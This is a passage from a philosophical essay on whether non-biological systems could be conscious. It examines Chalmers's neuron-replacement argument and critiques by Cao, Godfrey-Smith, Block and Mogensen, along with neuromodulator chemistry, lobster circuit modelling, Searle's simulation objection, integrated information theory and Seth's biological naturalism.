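| Nitric oxide | A gas that passes straight through cell membranes | The same gas, in the right amounts |
| Signalling outside synapses | Dopamine, serotonin, peptides and other chemicals in the surrounding fluid | The same chemicals, often where no partner cell is waiting |
| Astrocyte signalling | Glutamate, D-serine, adenosine | Transmitters that raise calcium in the astrocyte |
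| Metabolism | Changes in blood flow and energy supply | ATP, which is both a fuel and a signal |
| Self-modification | The cell's own recent activity, and growth factors from glia | Its own receptors, synapses and excitability |

The last row covers the changes a neuron makes to itself, which Cao counts as part of its output because they alter how it will respond later. A chip that matched a neuron's current responses perfectly, but by a fixed rule, would no longer match once the neuron changed. She allows that we might ignore such changes if we wanted to copy only a few hundred milliseconds of activity, though even then some may help keep the system stable.

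It is also unclear whether the surgeons should replace whole neurons. A single dendrite (an input branch) can produce local spikes and release transmitter while hardly affecting the rest of the cell. In an earlier paper, *Signaling in the Brain*, Cao asked whether synapses or glia might be better candidates than neurons for the brain's functional units.

Many of these chemicals also have several functions, and a substitute would have to perform all of them. Dopamine affects blood flow as well as cognition. Guanosine, a chemical relative of adenosine, acts on receptors of its own, and its effects only partly overlap with adenosine's. Replacing adenosine with guanosine would therefore disturb other signals. Cao illustrates the general point with a green brain. Colour has nothing to do with how a brain works, so functionalism doesn't rule out a green one. But probably no set of green materials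 could do everything a brain does, in which case a green functional duplicate is impossible.

None of this contradicts organisational invariance, as Cao herself says. Invariance is the claim that *if* two systems have the same organisation, they have the same experience. She asks whether anything non-biological could have the brain's organisation. Chalmers conceded in 1995 that if silicon could not do what neurons do, there would be no silicon duplicates, and silicon systems would be irrelevant to the principle.

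So Cao and Chalmers could both be right, but then Chalmers's argument would tell us little about machines. It would also lose much of its support, because it relies on the case of Joe, who is wrong about his own experience, and that case requires half-silicon brains to be possible. Chalmers replies that purely technical obstacles, such as a lack of room for the chips, do not affect the principle. He says that gradual replacement must be possible between *some* pairs of systems, and that it would be arbitrary for invariance to hold only for those.

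Cao's case is strong against a bare chip but weaker against every non-biological device, because a device can handle molecules without being alive. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* describes work by Keene and colleagues (2020), who connected an organic electronic device to dopamine-releasing cells. The dopamine changed the strength of the connection, much as activity changes a synapse. This involved only one chemical travelling in one direction, far less than everything in the table. The same paper quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who thinks that a perfect equivalent of a neuron would have to be "something more like a duplicate". In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, she leaves open how closely hardware must resemble the brain to match its abilities, and considers whether engineers may need synthetic biology.

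### The half-replaced brain

Suppose that the surgeons have replaced half the cells in a patch of cortex, astrocytes included. Consider one chemical that spreads through the fluid. Let *u*ⱼ be the rate at which cell *j* releases it, and let *K*ᵢⱼ measure how much of that release reaches cell *i*. Ignoring delays, the concentration at cell *i* is:

*c*ᵢ = Σⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ *u*ⱼ

If cell *i* is alive, *c*ᵢ must be a concentration of real molecules, because living receptors do not respond to anything else. Every artificial cell within reach of a living one must therefore release the real chemical. It must also remove the chemical from the fluid as fast as the original cell did, or its living neighbours will get too much.

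This makes the transducers harder to remove than Chalmers suggests. A wire can replace a synapse between two chips because the synapse affected only those two cells, but a chemical released between two chips may drift past both and reach a living cell. If surgeons replace a ball of tissue with radius *R*, and the chemical travels a distance *L*, only the replaced cells deeper than *L* can do without real molecules. They make up a fraction (1 − *L*/*R*)³ of the ball. In a ball with a radius of 100 micrometres, this fraction is 78% for a chemical that travels 8 micrometres, the average distance from a serotonin release site to a receptor. For a peptide that travels a millimetre, the fraction is zero until the ball's radius exceeds a millimetre, and only an eighth when the radius is 2 millimetres.

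So for much of the series, many of the artificial cells have to be chemical devices as well as electronic ones. A critic who thinks the chemicals matter could accept everything Chalmers says about these brains, and suggest that Joe's experience may persist without fading only because real dopamine is still acting in his brain.

Once the surgeons have replaced the last living cell, nothing in the system needs molecules. A computer could calculate each *c*ᵢ and send the number to the corresponding artificial cell. Chalmers needs this switch from molecules to computed numbers because no biochemical mechanism plays an essential role in his final case. But making the switch in every cell at once would be a huge physical change, quite unlike replacing one neuron. The critic could say that experience disappears at that step, and the disappearance would be neither arbitrary nor out of proportion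 to its cause.

The functionalist can answer by dividing the step. Let *ĉ*ᵢ be the computed concentration, and build the artificial cells so that each one responds to a mixture of the measured and computed values:

*s*ᵢ = (1 − λ) *c*ᵢ + λ *ĉ*ᵢ

At λ = 0 the cells respond only to molecules, and at λ = 1 only to numbers. As long as the computer is accurate, *c*ᵢ and *ĉ*ᵢ are equal, so *s*ᵢ stays the same whatever λ is. The engineers can raise λ in a thousand small steps, and every cell will carry on as before. By the end the molecules no longer affect anything, so the engineers can stop releasing them. If experience has gone by then, there are the same two options as before: either it vanished during one tiny adjustment, or it faded while the subject insisted that nothing had changed. The engineers could also switch λ back and forth between 0 and 1, which gives a chemical version of the dancing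 argument.

*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) similarly extends the thought experiment so that surgeons gradually replace the connections between neurons as well as the neurons themselves. The target is integrated information theory, which seems to require physical feedback connections for consciousness, so leaving them in place would not challenge the theory. Chemicals in the fluid are another kind of connection, so a thorough replacement has to include them too.

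So the argument still holds at the last step if raising λ preserves the organisation. It does by Chalmers's definition, which doesn't specify what any state is made of. A critic may object that a computed concentration only describes a real one, in which case the organisation changes as λ rises. The thought experiment is no reply to this objection, because it has to assume from the start that the organisation stays the same.

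### Small errors and noise

In practice *ĉ*ᵢ would never equal *c*ᵢ exactly. If functional sameness comes in degrees, as Godfrey-Smith thinks, each new chip makes the brain work slightly differently. As these differences build up, the person's behaviour changes too, at least in its fine details. Godfrey-Smith concludes that we have no reason to expect experience to stay the same, and that it may change "first a little, then a lot."

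Chalmers's reply about noise applies to each chip separately. If a chip's response always falls within the range of responses the neuron might have given, the chip is doing something the neuron could have done.

Godfrey-Smith replies that this compares the neuron and the chip over a single operation. A neuron's own activity changes it, so the rules it follows keep shifting, and small differences between the neuron and the chip compound.

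A rough calculation shows when each of them would be right. Suppose a neuron's response varies randomly with a typical spread σ, and the chip's response is always off by a small amount *b* in the same direction. If the effects add up, after *n* operations the chip's error has grown to *bn*, while the brain's random drift has grown only to about σ√*n*. The error equals the noise when *n* = (σ/*b*)². If *b* is a hundredth of σ, the error in any single operation would be far too small to notice, but the accumulated error would equal the noise after 10,000 operations, or about 17 minutes at ten operations a second.

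Now suppose the brain also corrects itself, removing 1% of any accumulated deviation at each operation. The chip's error then levels off at 100*b*, which equals σ, while the random drift levels off at about 7σ, so the copy stays within the noise indefinitely. How much errors compound therefore depends on how well the brain corrects deviations and whether the copy has the same corrective machinery. Cao mentions mechanisms that keep neurons' activity within a working range, some of which depend on a growth factor released by glia. But the brain keeps some changes as memories instead of correcting them, and Godfrey-Smith's point is stronger for those changes.

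How exact the copy must be also depends on the claim it is meant to support. Small differences are enough to refute the claim that the replaced brain has *exactly* the same experience, but they do much less to show that Robot has no experience. Even if Joe's neurons run a millisecond late, he is still badly wrong when he calls a faded pink bright red. For Joe to recognise a loss of experience, he would have to function much more differently, and then he would no longer be even an approximate duplicate.

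*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* defines duplication relative to a model of the brain, rather than as perfect copying. A device duplicates a brain if it has the properties and causal processes that the model specifies. This definition makes clear what an exact copy is, but we still have to decide which model includes everything that matters to experience.

### How much lobster circuits can vary

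We do know something about how precisely one small circuit has to be built. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern in which three groups of neurons in the stomach of crabs, lobsters and other crustaceans fire bursts in turn. Their computer model had three cells and seven synapses. They used five or six versions of each cell and gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero up to nearly enough to clamp the receiving cell's voltage. This gave 150 combinations of cells and 135,000 combinations of synapses, and they simulated all 20,250,000 resulting circuits.

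About 4 million circuits (20%) produced the three bursts in the right order. The team then applied a stricter test, which required a circuit to fall within the normal range on 15 measures, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. The team based these ranges on recordings from 99 lobsters. Of all the circuits, 452,516 (2.2%) passed, and they included all 150 combinations of cells. Among the circuits that passed, six of the seven synapses varied over the full range of strengths. The exception was the synapse from the LP cell to the PY cell, which was nearly always weak.

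Even circuits with almost identical rhythms could differ greatly inside. The team picked one circuit with a medium-speed rhythm and found 633 that came within 10% of it on all 15 measures. Within that group, the strengths of most synapses varied over the full range.

This supports Chalmers on one point. A nervous system can work properly without each parameter having one exact value, so a copy may not need to match every value. It also fits an argument by the philosophers Aizawa and Gillett, whom Cao cites, that different physical systems can realise the same mental state because a change in one part can compensate for a change in another.

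But 97.8% of the circuits failed, so an engineer would have to choose the values carefully. Whether a synapse can be strong or weak depends on the circuit's other properties. The circuits that passed have similar outputs, but the dependencies between their parts differ. Chalmers counts those dependencies as part of a system's organisation, so the circuits are not duplicates in his sense. If experience depends on internal organisation, two brains could behave alike and still have different experiences.

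Real pyloric circuits produce many different rhythms when different neuromodulators act on them. Prinz and colleagues warn that fewer of the models might pass if they also had to respond correctly to modulators. Two circuits that match under one chemical condition might behave differently under another. A later study, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, added a neuromodulatory current to the model and tested 100 circuits with similar outputs. Changing the strength of the synapses disrupted the rhythm less than changing the properties of the cells themselves.

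The lobster study also doesn't test whether the material matters. Every circuit in it represents ordinary neurons with ordinary ion channels, in different amounts. Varying those amounts cannot show whether something other than an ion channel could do the same job, or whether a lobster's stomach rhythm has anything to do with experience.

### Whether Joe could be wrong

Some critics accept that chips could preserve the organisation perfectly and still reject the argument. Ned Block, who suspects that the brain's mixture of electrical and chemical signalling matters to consciousness, grants for the sake of argument that the operation would leave behaviour unchanged. According to Godfrey-Smith, Block objects that inferring unchanged experience from this begs the question, because the two sides disagree about whether experience can change while behaviour stays the same.

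Block makes the same complaint about the claim that Joe is healthy. Chalmers says that Joe's mind works properly because it has the same organisation as a healthy person's. Mogensen reports Block's reply that Joe's introspection fails completely, and that this is a malfunction by any natural standard. We can call Joe healthy only if we have already decided that organisation is all that matters.

I'd be too quick to dismiss Chalmers on this basis, since he offers the argument as a test of plausibility rather than a proof.

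His evidence is that rational people generally judge their own experiences well. But those people all have brains made of living cells, so we can't infer from this how reliable introspection would be in a half-silicon brain.

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, doubts that introspection is reliable enough to support the dancing qualia argument. If what reaches the front of the brain is exactly the same before and after the switch, he thinks it would not be absurd for introspection to miss a real change in experience. Chalmers agrees that the person would not notice, but they disagree about how surprising this would be.

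Mogensen's solution does not require anyone to be wrong about their experience. Suppose a vivid experience of the basketball game is identical to a pattern of *brain* activity across many regions. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that a brain is producing it. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the metal with gold. At some point there is no fact about whether the pedestal holds a bronze of Aristotle, but it never holds a bronze of someone else. Likewise, there may be no fact about whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but he never has a faded one, so he is never a conscious person who mistakes pink for red. Experience does not suddenly vanish either, because no single replacement takes Joe from definitely having it to definitely lacking it.

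Some philosophers think that even vague words have sharp but unknowable boundaries, and on their view experience would vanish at a single step. Mogensen argues that this is less strange than it sounds. If someone keeps writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks", pressing more lightly each time, the writing fades until no sentence is left, but every sentence before that describes equally bright socks. Perhaps what carries an experience can likewise decay while the colours experienced stay vivid until the experience ends.

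The order of replacement causes more trouble. If the surgeons begin with all the neurons that handle vision, we might expect Joe to go blind without noticing, while his hearing remains intact. To avoid this, Mogensen needs holism, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. On this view, Joe's hearing is conscious only if the whole pattern, including the silicon part that handles vision, still counts as brain activity. Blindness from brain damage is different because the whole pattern contains no visual information.

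Mogensen admits that both vagueness and holism are controversial. Chalmers rejects vagueness but accepts holism, with some caveats. People who reject holism often do so because they think activity at the back of the brain can be conscious by itself, even when the person cannot report it. But if that is true, even people with healthy brains can have experiences that don't match their judgements about them, and Chalmers's case against Joe is much weaker.

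A critic who thinks experience requires real neuromodulators could use this defence for the last step of the replacement. On this view, when the artificial cells respond half to molecules and half to numbers, there may be no fact about whether the system runs on dopamine, and so no fact about whether it feels anything. The defence works equally well for neurons, dopamine or living tissue in general, so it gives no reason to think experience requires any of them.

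## Whether simulating a chemical process is enough

Even if a computer tracked every chemical concentration in a brain, including the calcium in each astrocyte, as precisely as anyone could want, a critic could still say that it only describes the brain. The best-known argument for this comes from the philosopher John Searle. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, and a simulated stomach digests no food. Searle saw no more reason to expect a simulated brain to feel anything. He thought consciousness is a biological feature of brains, as digestion is of stomachs, and that it arises from processes that extend down to the level of chemistry.

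The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, distinguishes simulating a process from realising a property. A computer simulates a process if it runs a computation that describes the process, and it realises a property if it actually has that property. Simulations generally lack the causal powers of what they simulate, so we can be sure that simulating something also realises it only if computation alone is enough to produce it. Computation alone is obviously not enough to produce a storm or digestion.

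Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, imagine a program that simulates a desktop calculator by mimicking its logic gates. When someone types in 2 + 2 and the program displays 4, it has really added the numbers, so simulation is enough for addition. They also point out that digital currency is real currency, but that nobody can eat a digital tikka masala.

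### What the examples leave open

We can sort these examples easily because we already know what each thing requires. Rain has to be wet, but a sum only has to be right. Chandaria and colleagues make this more precise with the idea of coarse-graining, which means describing a system at a lower resolution by grouping together states that differ only in details we have chosen to ignore. Let *s* be the complete physical state of a system, and let *g*(*s*) be the state of the algorithm it is running. Many physical states share the same *g*(*s*), because a laptop and a person with index cards can sort a list by the same method. A property *P* survives every faithful simulation of the algorithm if it depends only on *g*(*s*):

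if *g*(*s*) = *g*(*s*′), then *P*(*s*) = *P*(*s*′)

The total of a sum passes this test and wetness fails it, but nobody has shown whether experience passes. Chandaria and colleagues conclude that Searle's argument doesn't settle this question because it assumes an answer to it. Seth, one of their co-authors, uses the rainstorm in his own article only to show that a simulation doesn't necessarily realise what it simulates.

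This seems right as a verdict on Searle's argument, though the examples shift the burden of proof. Someone who says that a simulated brain would be conscious needs a reason beyond the accuracy of the simulation. One popular reason is that a simulated storm would feel wet to simulated people inside it. Seth answers that this assumes simulated people can feel things, which is the point in dispute. It would be just as circular to argue that they can't because the computer running the storm stays dry.

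Storms can also form in different materials, which limits the storm example's use against substrate independence. Jupiter's Great Red Spot, for instance, is a storm in an atmosphere made mostly of hydrogen and helium. If consciousness were like a storm in this respect, and no computation could realise it, computational functionalism would be false, but a suitable machine with no brain chemistry might still be conscious.

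### Organisational invariants

Chalmers's reply to Searle explains why minds might differ from storms. He thinks experience is an organisational invariant, meaning that a system keeps it as long as its causal pattern stays the same. Digestion is not an invariant, because if we replaced a stomach's parts and contents with metal pieces that affected one another in the same pattern, they would not break down food. On his view, though, a simulation that preserves the brain's causal pattern also preserves the experience.

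This depends on two assumptions. One is that experience is an organisational invariant, which Chalmers supports with thought experiments about replacing neurons. Ned Block objected that these beg the question, but according to the blog post *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, he has since changed his mind, which weakens the objection somewhat.

The other assumption is that a computer running the simulation has the brain's causal pattern. Searle and Putnam both doubted that there is any objective, non-trivial fact about which algorithm a physical system is running. If we can choose freely how to match physical states to the steps of a program, we can find almost any program in almost anything. Campero and colleagues describe how Chalmers and the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini resist this by requiring that the states have the right causes as well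 as occur in the right sequence. On such an account, the match must also hold for states the system never enters. For example, if a stored number had been higher, the numbers that depend on it would have to have changed as the model specifies. A running computer meets this requirement, but a wall or a bucket of water almost certainly does not.

But passing the test might still not give the computer all of the causal relations that matter.

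### One modulator and two neurons

An example with two neurons that release and respond to the same modulator shows which relations a computer preserves. Each neuron behaves like the self-exciting unit described earlier, with activity *r*₁ or *r*₂, and both have the gain *g* = 0.5 + 2*m*, where *m* is the concentration of the modulator around them.

In tissue, an active neuron releases modulator molecules that reach its own receptors and its neighbour's, and raise the gain of both cells. At the same time, pumps on both cells take the molecules back up, so a molecule that one cell removes can't reach the other.

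An ordinary computer advances the same system by a small time step Δ, perhaps a thousandth of a second:

*r*₁ ← *r*₁ + (Δ/τ)(−*r*₁ + tanh(*g r*₁))

*r*₂ ← *r*₂ + (Δ/τ)(−*r*₂ + tanh(*g r*₂))

*m* ← *m* + (Δ/*T*)(−*m* + ½(*r*₁² + *r*₂²))

The arrow means "replace the old value with this one". The processor fetches *r*₁ and *m* from memory, calculates the gain and the new *r*₁, and sets the result aside. It then repeats these steps for *r*₂ using the same circuits. It calculates the new *m* from the old values, then writes all three results back to memory. While the numbers are in memory, *m* has no effect on *r*₁ or *r*₂.

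| Causal relation in the tissue | On an ordinary computer |
|---|---|
| More modulator raises the gain of both neurons | Survives: a higher stored *m* raises both gains |
| Active neurons add to the modulator | Survives |
| Modulator that one neuron takes up is unavailable to the other | Survives if the program has a term for it |
| Each change takes a certain time | Survives in simulated time, and in real time if the computer keeps pace |
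| The modulator acts on both neurons at once | Lost: the processor updates one neuron and then the other |
| Each neuron is a separate part that affects the other through the fluid | Lost: the same circuits do the work of both neurons and the fluid |

The surviving relations are real causal relations. If an engineer changed the stored *m* from 0.2 to 0.4 and held it there, the gain of both neurons would rise from 0.9 to 1.3. The effect of a brief push would then persist in both neurons instead of fading. This supports Chalmers's claim that a running simulation contains causes as well as descriptions of causes.

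It is harder to say whether the lost relations matter. A second processor could update *r*₂ at the same time as *r*₁, restoring the simultaneity, but each processor would still have to fetch *m* before *m* could have any effect. A functionalist can reply that the modulator doesn't change the gain directly in tissue either, because it acts through receptors and several proteins. If those intermediaries are harmless, it's not obvious why a processor should be different. The critic's best answer is that a neuron's receptors belong to that neuron, while the same processor circuits compute every part of the system in turn.

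### Requiring the physical parts to interact

Some philosophers and scientists therefore take a position between Chalmers's and Searle's. They accept that the material doesn't matter in itself, but think a conscious system's physical parts must affect one another in the right way. Chandaria and colleagues call this "intrinsic causal-structure functionalism". It is compatible with substrate independence, because silicon parts could affect one another as neurons do. But it rules out computational functionalism, because two machines can run the same algorithm while their physical parts interact differently.

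One argument for the requirement comes from a worry about functionalism. Seth describes work by Derek Shiller, who argues that if we can divide a system into parts however we like, a bucket of water might briefly have the functional organisation of a brain. To avoid this, Shiller proposes limits on what counts as a part. One is that a part must play its role through its own causal powers. The stored *m* fits this badly, since it can't do anything without a processor and a program. But the bucket worry doesn't by itself justify so strict a limit, because Chalmers's counterfactual test already deals with most such cases.

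Integrated information theory is the best-developed view of this kind. Giulio Tononi and his colleagues start from features of experience. Each experience carries information, because it is one specific experience out of many possible ones, and it is also unified. They infer that whatever physically underlies an experience must have matching features. According to the theory, an experience is identical to a cause–effect structure, which is all the ways a system's present state constrains its possible past and future states. Φ (phi) measures how much of this structure would disappear if we divided the system where division disrupts it least.

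Two units, A and B, are enough to show the idea, though the full calculation is more complicated. Suppose that each unit copies the other's state at every step. If we cut the link from A to B and feed B random noise instead, we can no longer predict B's next state from the pair's present state. Cutting the link from B to A loses just as much information. Now suppose that A influences B but B does not influence A. A division that cuts only the influence of B on A then loses nothing, because there is none to cut. Φ depends on the division that loses the least, so it is zero. The theory therefore implies that a network in which signals travel only one way has no experience, however intelligent it is.

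Simulating a system doesn't preserve its Φ. Chandaria and colleagues report an example by Findlay and colleagues (2024), who designed a 117-unit computer to reproduce exactly the output of a network of four on/off units with feedback between them. The network had a Φ of 391.25 "ibits" (the theory's unit), while the computer had less than 6.

This shows that Φ can differ greatly between systems with the same outputs. However, Chandaria and colleagues note that the two systems also use different algorithms, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of the hardware, and a computational functionalist could also say that they differ in experience. Findlay and colleagues calculated both Φ values from the theory's own formula, so the result shows what the theory implies but isn't independent evidence that Φ tracks consciousness.

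Integrated information theory also faces the extended replacement argument described earlier, in which surgeons replace the connections between neurons as well as the neurons themselves. Defenders of the theory have to accept that if Φ collapsed during the replacement, the person would lose most of their experience without being able to say so.

The theory implies that neuromodulators matter through how they make cells constrain one another, so dopamine would have no special status. But nobody can work out how much the brain's modulators contribute to its Φ, because the number of ways to divide a system grows too fast with the number of units. There are 31 ways to split six units into two groups, and about 4 × 10⁹⁰ ways to split the 302 neurons of *C. elegans*.

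### Chips with interacting parts

If the physical parts have to interact, the choice of hardware could decide whether a machine is conscious. Most computers keep memory and processing apart and run on a central clock. Neuromorphic chips copy some features of the brain's layout. Many have artificial neurons that send a pulse to others only after receiving enough input. Some use memristors, components that store a value where they process signals. Chandaria and colleagues think such hardware may be more integrated than a conventional chip, and so a better candidate for consciousness according to integrated information theory.

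A modulator's concentration on such a chip could be a number that a conventional controller looks up and sends to each artificial neuron in turn, but this would reintroduce the central intermediary. Alternatively, the concentration could be the voltage on a wire that touches both neurons' circuits. The neurons' own activity could charge the wire, and a rise in voltage would increase both gains at once. This would restore the last two relations in the table without any dopamine. The chip might still not have a high Φ, since that depends on everything else it is connected to, but the modulator would no longer be an obstacle.

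Even a conventional computer might keep more of the important relations if we described it more coarsely. Chandaria and colleagues suggest looking at larger functional modules instead of individual transistors. We could then ask whether many modules read from and write to a shared state, whether a change to one spreads through the rest, and whether cutting the links between them makes the whole system break down. By those standards, the simulated modulator looks much more like the real one, because both neurons read *m* and both change it. So the conclusion that the computer has lost the important relations also depends on how finely we describe it.

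Opponents of machine consciousness disagree about whether life matters to consciousness. Seth, Block and Tononi argue in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (2026) that intelligence alone is not enough for subjective experience. But Tononi's theory allows a non-living chip to be conscious if its parts interact in the right way. Seth, who thinks life matters most, points out that this theory gives life no special role.

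### The level that fixes experience

Chandaria and colleagues organise these disagreements by identifying each theory's critical level, the coarsest description of a system that still includes everything its experience depends on. They distinguish five levels, from coarsest to finest: behaviour, the computation that produces it, the causal relations among physical parts, the functions by which an organism keeps itself alive, and the organism's interaction with its environment. Searle's argument would succeed if the critical level lay anywhere below computation.

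The levels are an idealisation, because a theory may need conditions from several at once. In that case, the finest level required counts as the critical one. The paper doesn't settle which theory is right, but it includes a Bayesian model for combining people's confidence in the theories with evidence about a particular system.

Neuromodulators don't clearly belong to any one of these levels. A rise in gain that lets a neuron retain information about its input is easy to describe as part of a computation. A modulator's action on many cells at once belongs to the level of physical relations. Modulators also help keep the body alive. For example, the noradrenaline neurons that respond to a fish's failed swims also affect its breathing. A critic who cites neuromodulators against computational functionalism therefore has to say which of these facts experience depends on, and why.

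### Seth's biological naturalism

Seth defines biological naturalism as the view that only living systems are conscious, though some living systems may not be. He allows that something not based on carbon might count as alive. He distinguishes a weaker and a stronger version of this view.

On the weaker version, consciousness depends on functions that only living systems can perform. A standard digital computer may approximate these functions but can't perform them. Candidates include fine timing, electromagnetic fields and freely diffusing transmitters. Function and material are still separate on this version, so it doesn't contradict substrate independence, but it implies that only living matter can have the right organisation.

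On the stronger version, which Seth favours, consciousness depends on intrinsic properties of living material. This could mean that the relevant functions involve the material by definition, as digestion involves real food. Or it could mean that consciousness depends directly on the material and functions play no part in the explanation. Only the second reading clearly conflicts with substrate independence. Seth doesn't choose between them, because what looks like an intrinsic property at one level may turn out to be functional organisation at a finer one. If so, he says, "then so be it", since life would still matter. But a functionalist willing to describe functions at a fine enough level could then agree with him.

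Seth's positive case begins with the idea that the brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting its errors. It also predicts signals from inside the body, mainly to keep things such as temperature and blood pressure within safe limits, and he thinks that emotions are experiences of this regulation. Each cell also works to stay alive by constantly rebuilding its own parts and boundary, which biologists call autopoiesis, or self-production. Seth connects perception to this cellular process through the free energy principle, a mathematical theory in which both living and perceiving involve keeping down a quantity related to how surprising a system's sensory signals are. If he is right, no line separates the processes that keep an organism alive from those that produce its experience.

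His most concrete evidence for this continuity comes from a study by Chintaluri and Vogels (2023), in which some spikes help protect neurons from damaging by-products of their metabolism. A spike would then both carry a signal and help maintain the neuron. This is a good reason to expect difficulty in separating what neurons signal from how they stay alive. But it doesn't show that the maintenance contributes to experience, and a simulation could include the by-products as further variables.

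Most of the published criticism concerns this gap. In his reply *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, the philosopher Leonard Dung points out that the argument needs two premises, that some feature belongs only to living systems and that consciousness requires it. In *The Appeal of (Semi-?) Biological Naturalism about Consciousness* (2026), on his blog The Splintered Mind, Schwitzgebel finds the same two steps in every biological argument against conscious AI.

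Critics have disputed both steps. Schwitzgebel argues that a robot could produce and maintain itself, and that desktop computers arguably already do so to some extent. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, welcomes Seth's project but thinks most of the properties he discusses might not be unique to living systems. The blog post adds that a function can be non-computational without being biological. For example, an ordinary computer gives off heat and can hold a door open. So even if consciousness did depend on something other than computation, Seth would still need to show that only living things have it.

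The objection to the second step is more damaging. Matthias Michel notes that sponges, bacteria and yeast also minimise free energy, and that people go on breathing and fighting infections under general anaesthesia. Stephen Fleming and Nicholas Shea similarly ask for evidence that Seth's properties are present only when consciousness is. Seth can partly answer this, because he claims only that life is necessary for consciousness, which allows for living things without experience. But these cases show that self-maintenance can't explain the difference between a conscious brain and an unconscious one, and Seth leaves open what else is needed.

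Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, calls Seth's defence of biological naturalism valuable but thinks Seth's reliance on prediction is "probably a wrong turn". Godfrey-Smith has suggested instead that metabolism might be necessary for consciousness, in a sense that involves the spontaneous motion of molecules. In his blog post, Schwitzgebel calls this an intriguing possibility but says Godfrey-Smith offers little positive argument for it.

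Seth admits in his article that his case may be wrong, but he argues that biological naturalism is no more speculative than computational functionalism because every known conscious system is alive. Every known conscious system also has neurons and an evolutionary history, so their all being alive doesn't show which shared feature matters. Chandaria and colleagues cite Seth's 2026 reply to his commentators, *The stuff matters*, for the idea that consciousness may depend on relations between levels, so that no single level contains everything that matters. If that is right, a simulation could compute every concentration correctly and still lack the link between a neuron's signals and the metabolism that keeps it alive.

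## The claim that the particular chemicals matter

When a critic says that dopamine matters to experience, there are at least three things they might mean.

People who say that a particular chemical such as dopamine matters might be making any of three claims. The profile claim is that dopamine matters because of its causal profile: which receptors it binds and how tightly, how neurons make it, and how quickly they clear it away. The mechanism claim is that experience depends on the brain's electrochemical mechanism, in which electrical signals inside cells trigger chemical signals between them, which trigger electrical signals in turn. On this view, another molecule could perhaps replace dopamine, but only if it worked in the same sort of way. The substance claim is that dopamine contributes something to experience apart from anything it does, so a substitute with all of dopamine's effects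 would still change what the person feels.

A functionalist can accept the profile claim, because a molecule's causal profile is part of the brain's functional organisation. The mechanism claim contradicts computational functionalism, since a computer could perform the right computation without the mechanism. But the claim is compatible with substrate independence if we describe the organisation finely enough to include the mechanism. Only the substance claim contradicts substrate independence outright.

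Few critics defend the substance claim. In *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, Godfrey-Smith (2026) says that biological naturalism is not the view that two systems could do exactly the same things, internally and externally, yet differ in consciousness because of what they are made of. He thinks that what a system does depends on its physical make-up, and that a brain has internal activities that no program could give a present-day computer. Chandaria and colleagues similarly treat views that tie consciousness to a material as limits on which materials can realise a given organisation.

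### Thagard's chemical computer

Thagard argued that chemistry changes what each cell in a neural network can do internally, which other cells it can affect, and when. Inside a cell, proteins work as switches, and a single enzyme can activate hundreds of molecules at the next stage of a reaction. Hormones let cells affect distant ones. For example, a neuron in the hypothalamus can release a hormone that reaches the adrenal glands, which then release hormones that travel back and change how other neurons fire. A signal crosses an electrical synapse in a few microseconds and a chemical one in about half a millisecond, while some neuropeptides act for hours or days.

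One of his examples is the NMDA receptor, which responds to glutamate. Its channel opens only if glutamate has attached and earlier signals have changed the voltage across the cell's membrane. The receptor therefore detects when two events coincide, which allows a simple kind of learning. A model that recorded only whether glutamate excites or inhibits would leave this out.

All of this is evidence for the profile claim. Thagard concedes that the brain "might have evolved with purely electrical pathways". He also cites a proof that chemical reactions can carry out the operations of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. He concludes that calling cells computers is more than a metaphor, and a functionalist has no reason to object.

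Thagard also thought that chemistry made the brain much harder for a computer to match. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had estimated the brain's speed at about 20 million billion calculations per second by counting neurons and their connections. Thagard suggested counting proteins as well, with about a billion in each of 100 billion neurons. He gave the total as 10¹⁷, but his figures multiply to 10²⁰, a thousand times more. He wasn't sure that each protein should count as a processor, and the answer affects only how large a computer would have to be.

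At the end of the paper, Thagard goes further and says we should not expect a computer to have "anything like human consciousness", because human consciousness is tied to emotion and so to "our peculiar brain chemistry". His evidence is mostly about drugs and hormones. Antipsychotics dampen dopamine activity, Prozac makes serotonin available for longer, and oxytocin increases feelings of social bonding. But each of these chemicals changes how cells affect one another, so a functionalist would also expect them to change how people feel. To support the substance claim, Thagard would need a case in which the chemistry and the feeling changed but the cells' effects on one another did not, and none of his examples is like this.

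In a later paper, *Energy requirements undermine substrate independence and mind-body functionalism*, he argued that substrate independence is less plausible because different materials need different amounts of energy to compute. This argument, too, is about what materials can do.

### Why bodies need particular chemicals

In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Dennett explained why a nervous system might need particular chemicals even if functionalism is true. A thermostat can signal to a boiler through a wire, a radio link or a tube of compressed air, as long as the boiler has a suitable receiver. Nervous systems had less choice because they evolved in bodies whose cells already used chemical signals. They had to use molecules that those cells had receptors for, or put a converter everywhere the nervous system met the rest of the body.

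Dennett thought that minds depend on particular chemicals only because of how the body responds to them. He saw no more fear in adrenaline than silliness in a bottle of whisky. Adrenaline contributes to fear because of how the heart, liver and brain respond to it, and it might do nothing in a body with different receptors.

Dennett's explanation implies that whether a particular molecule is needed depends on its receptors. Dopamine might be irreplaceable if we kept its receptors, but another molecule might do just as well if we could also change the receptors and the pumps and enzymes that handle dopamine. This dependence could also help explain why very different animals use many of the same signalling chemicals. A mutation that altered a transmitter without altering its receptors would usually break the signal, so evolution would tend to preserve the transmitter whether or not it had a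 special connection to the mind. The use of the same chemicals across species is therefore weaker evidence for such a connection than it might seem.

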